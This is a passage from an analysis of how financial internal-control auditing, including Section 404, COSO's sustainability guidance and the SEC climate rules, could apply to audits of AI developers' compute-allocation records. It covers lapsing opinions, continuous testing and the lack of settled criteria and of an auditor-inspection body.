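Brundage and colleagues warn that changes at an AI company can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. This is a bigger problem for an opinion on controls than for an opinion on the figures. If internal use took 12.5% of compute in the first quarter, that will still be true in December. People use a controls opinion largely to judge the next figures, and it loses that value when the developer replaces the recording process.

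An auditor could attach conditions to its conclusion and withdraw it automatically when they no longer hold. For compute records, the opinion might lapse if the developer replaces its scheduler, lets a new kind of agent start jobs, or adds a data centre with more than 5% of the developer's chips. Any of these changes would trigger a new review of the affected controls.

The auditor could also test some controls continuously with little effort. For example, a program could submit an unlabeled job every day and raise an alarm if the scheduler accepted it. A yearly test is probably enough for controls that change slowly, such as the rule that a board committee reviews late label changes.

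This would cost more than an annual visit, and the auditor would need a permanent connection to the developer's systems, which some developers will resist for security reasons. If the auditor instead relies on the developer to report changes, the developer can leave out an awkward one by deciding it was too minor to mention. Even so, it is better for an opinion to lapse than for readers to keep trusting one that is out of date.

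### COSO's move into sustainability reporting

Companies have already tried to take internal control beyond finance. When COSO revised its framework in 2013, it removed the word "financial" from its reporting objective, so the framework covered reports of every kind. COSO's non-binding guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Sustainability Reporting (ICSR)* (2023), explains how each of the framework's seventeen principles applies to information such as greenhouse gas emissions, water use and staff turnover.

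Many of the difficulties it describes would be familiar to an AI developer. Companies hadn't collected much of this sustainability information before, or had collected it only to satisfy local rules. The information often sits in spreadsheets and emails with few formal controls. Companies pick parts of several reporting standards, so their figures aren't comparable. People who understand controls may not understand sustainability, and vice versa.

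The share of S&P 500 companies publishing sustainability reports rose from 20% in 2011 to 96% in 2021, yet in 2023 COSO still described internal control over these reports as not well established in practice. Many companies had improvised controls over a few important figures, but few seemed to have an integrated system. COSO did see a large change in attitudes since 2017, when most companies hadn't started. These impressions are rough because they come from interviews.

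Later evidence on adoption is indirect:

- IFAC (2026), the global federation of accountancy bodies, found that a third of companies with sustainability disclosures for 2024 referred to the new international standards, up from 16% a year earlier, but that companies still used a patchwork.
- KPMG's *ESG Assurance Maturity Index* (2025) described "mixed progress" towards outside assurance of sustainability information. KPMG sells that assurance.
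- ACCA and The IIA's *Internal Control Over Sustainability Data*, from two professional bodies, discusses COSO's guidance, which shows interest among accountants and internal auditors more than use by companies.

None of this shows how many companies follow COSO's guidance.

Legal pressure on companies has been weak. The EU's sustainability reporting directive requires companies to describe how their internal controls cover this reporting, according to BDO's *Navigating COSO’s Updated Sustainability Reporting Guidance*. Management writes that description, which provides much less assurance than an auditor's opinion on the controls. The EU has since moved to cover fewer companies and defer some duties, and the SEC's climate rules were still unsettled in 2025, according to PwC's *Global Sustainability Reporting Survey 2025*.

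The SEC's original climate proposal is an awkward precedent for starting with controls. It would have required larger companies to get limited assurance on their emissions figures first, and reasonable assurance two years later. The SEC could propose this because a widely used method for counting emissions already existed. AI developers probably have better raw data, since software meters the chips while companies often estimate emissions from suppliers' information. But unlike sustainability reporters, who can choose among several sets of criteria, AI developers have no criteria for allocating compute.

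COSO advises companies to start with the few figures that matter most to decisions, because a sustainability report can contain hundreds. For an AI developer, compute allocation and the list of actions that AI may take without approval would be sensible choices. COSO also notes that US antifraud rules cover everything a public company publishes, even outside its securities filings. A listed developer that posted a false automation figure on its website could therefore face a claim if the figure mattered to investors, whether or not an auditor had reviewed it.

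### Which lessons from Section 404 transfer

| Lesson from Section 404 | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test a control's design and its operation separately | Yes | Staff can ignore a good labelling rule or follow a bad one |
| Judge a weakness by the error it could allow | Yes, once there is a threshold | A regulator's dividing line can replace a share of profit |
| Auditors expose weaknesses that management doesn't report | Probably | A developer close to a threshold also has a reason to keep quiet |
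| A poor controls audit can be worse than none | Yes | An auditor who wrongly trusts the log will check fewer jobs |
| Much of the cost is fixed | Yes | The developers concerned are large |
| Investors may reward good controls | Doubtful | The evidence is disputed, and governments are the main readers here |
| Companies with weak controls usually still publish sound figures | Only with a figures opinion | At public companies, the auditor checks the figures too |

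Settled accounting rules are the condition that AI developers most clearly lack. Most research on Section 404 measures success by restatements, and a company can restate a figure only if there was a right way to calculate it. Compute allocation has no settled method of calculation, so nobody could repeat those studies on it today.

Financial auditors can also rely on double-entry bookkeeping, in which every transaction goes into the books twice. When the restaurant chain receives $2,140 of chicken, it adds $2,140 to its food costs and $2,140 to what it owes the supplier. If a clerk makes only one of the entries, the books don't balance. The supplier keeps its own record of the sale, and the bank has a record of the payment.

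A compute log has one entry for each job. The closest equivalent to balancing the books is reconciling the log to the capacity of the chips, which would reveal missing hours but not hours recorded in the wrong category. Double entry wouldn't help much with miscategorized hours either. ADM's books balanced because both sides of the transaction belonged to the same company, so whatever its Nutrition segment gained, another segment lost.

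Section 404 also depends on the PCAOB's inspections of auditors, and AI auditing has no equivalent. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would use government-approved standards and could revoke accreditation. Until something like it exists, a developer could choose the least demanding firm, and nobody would inspect the tests behind a clean opinion.
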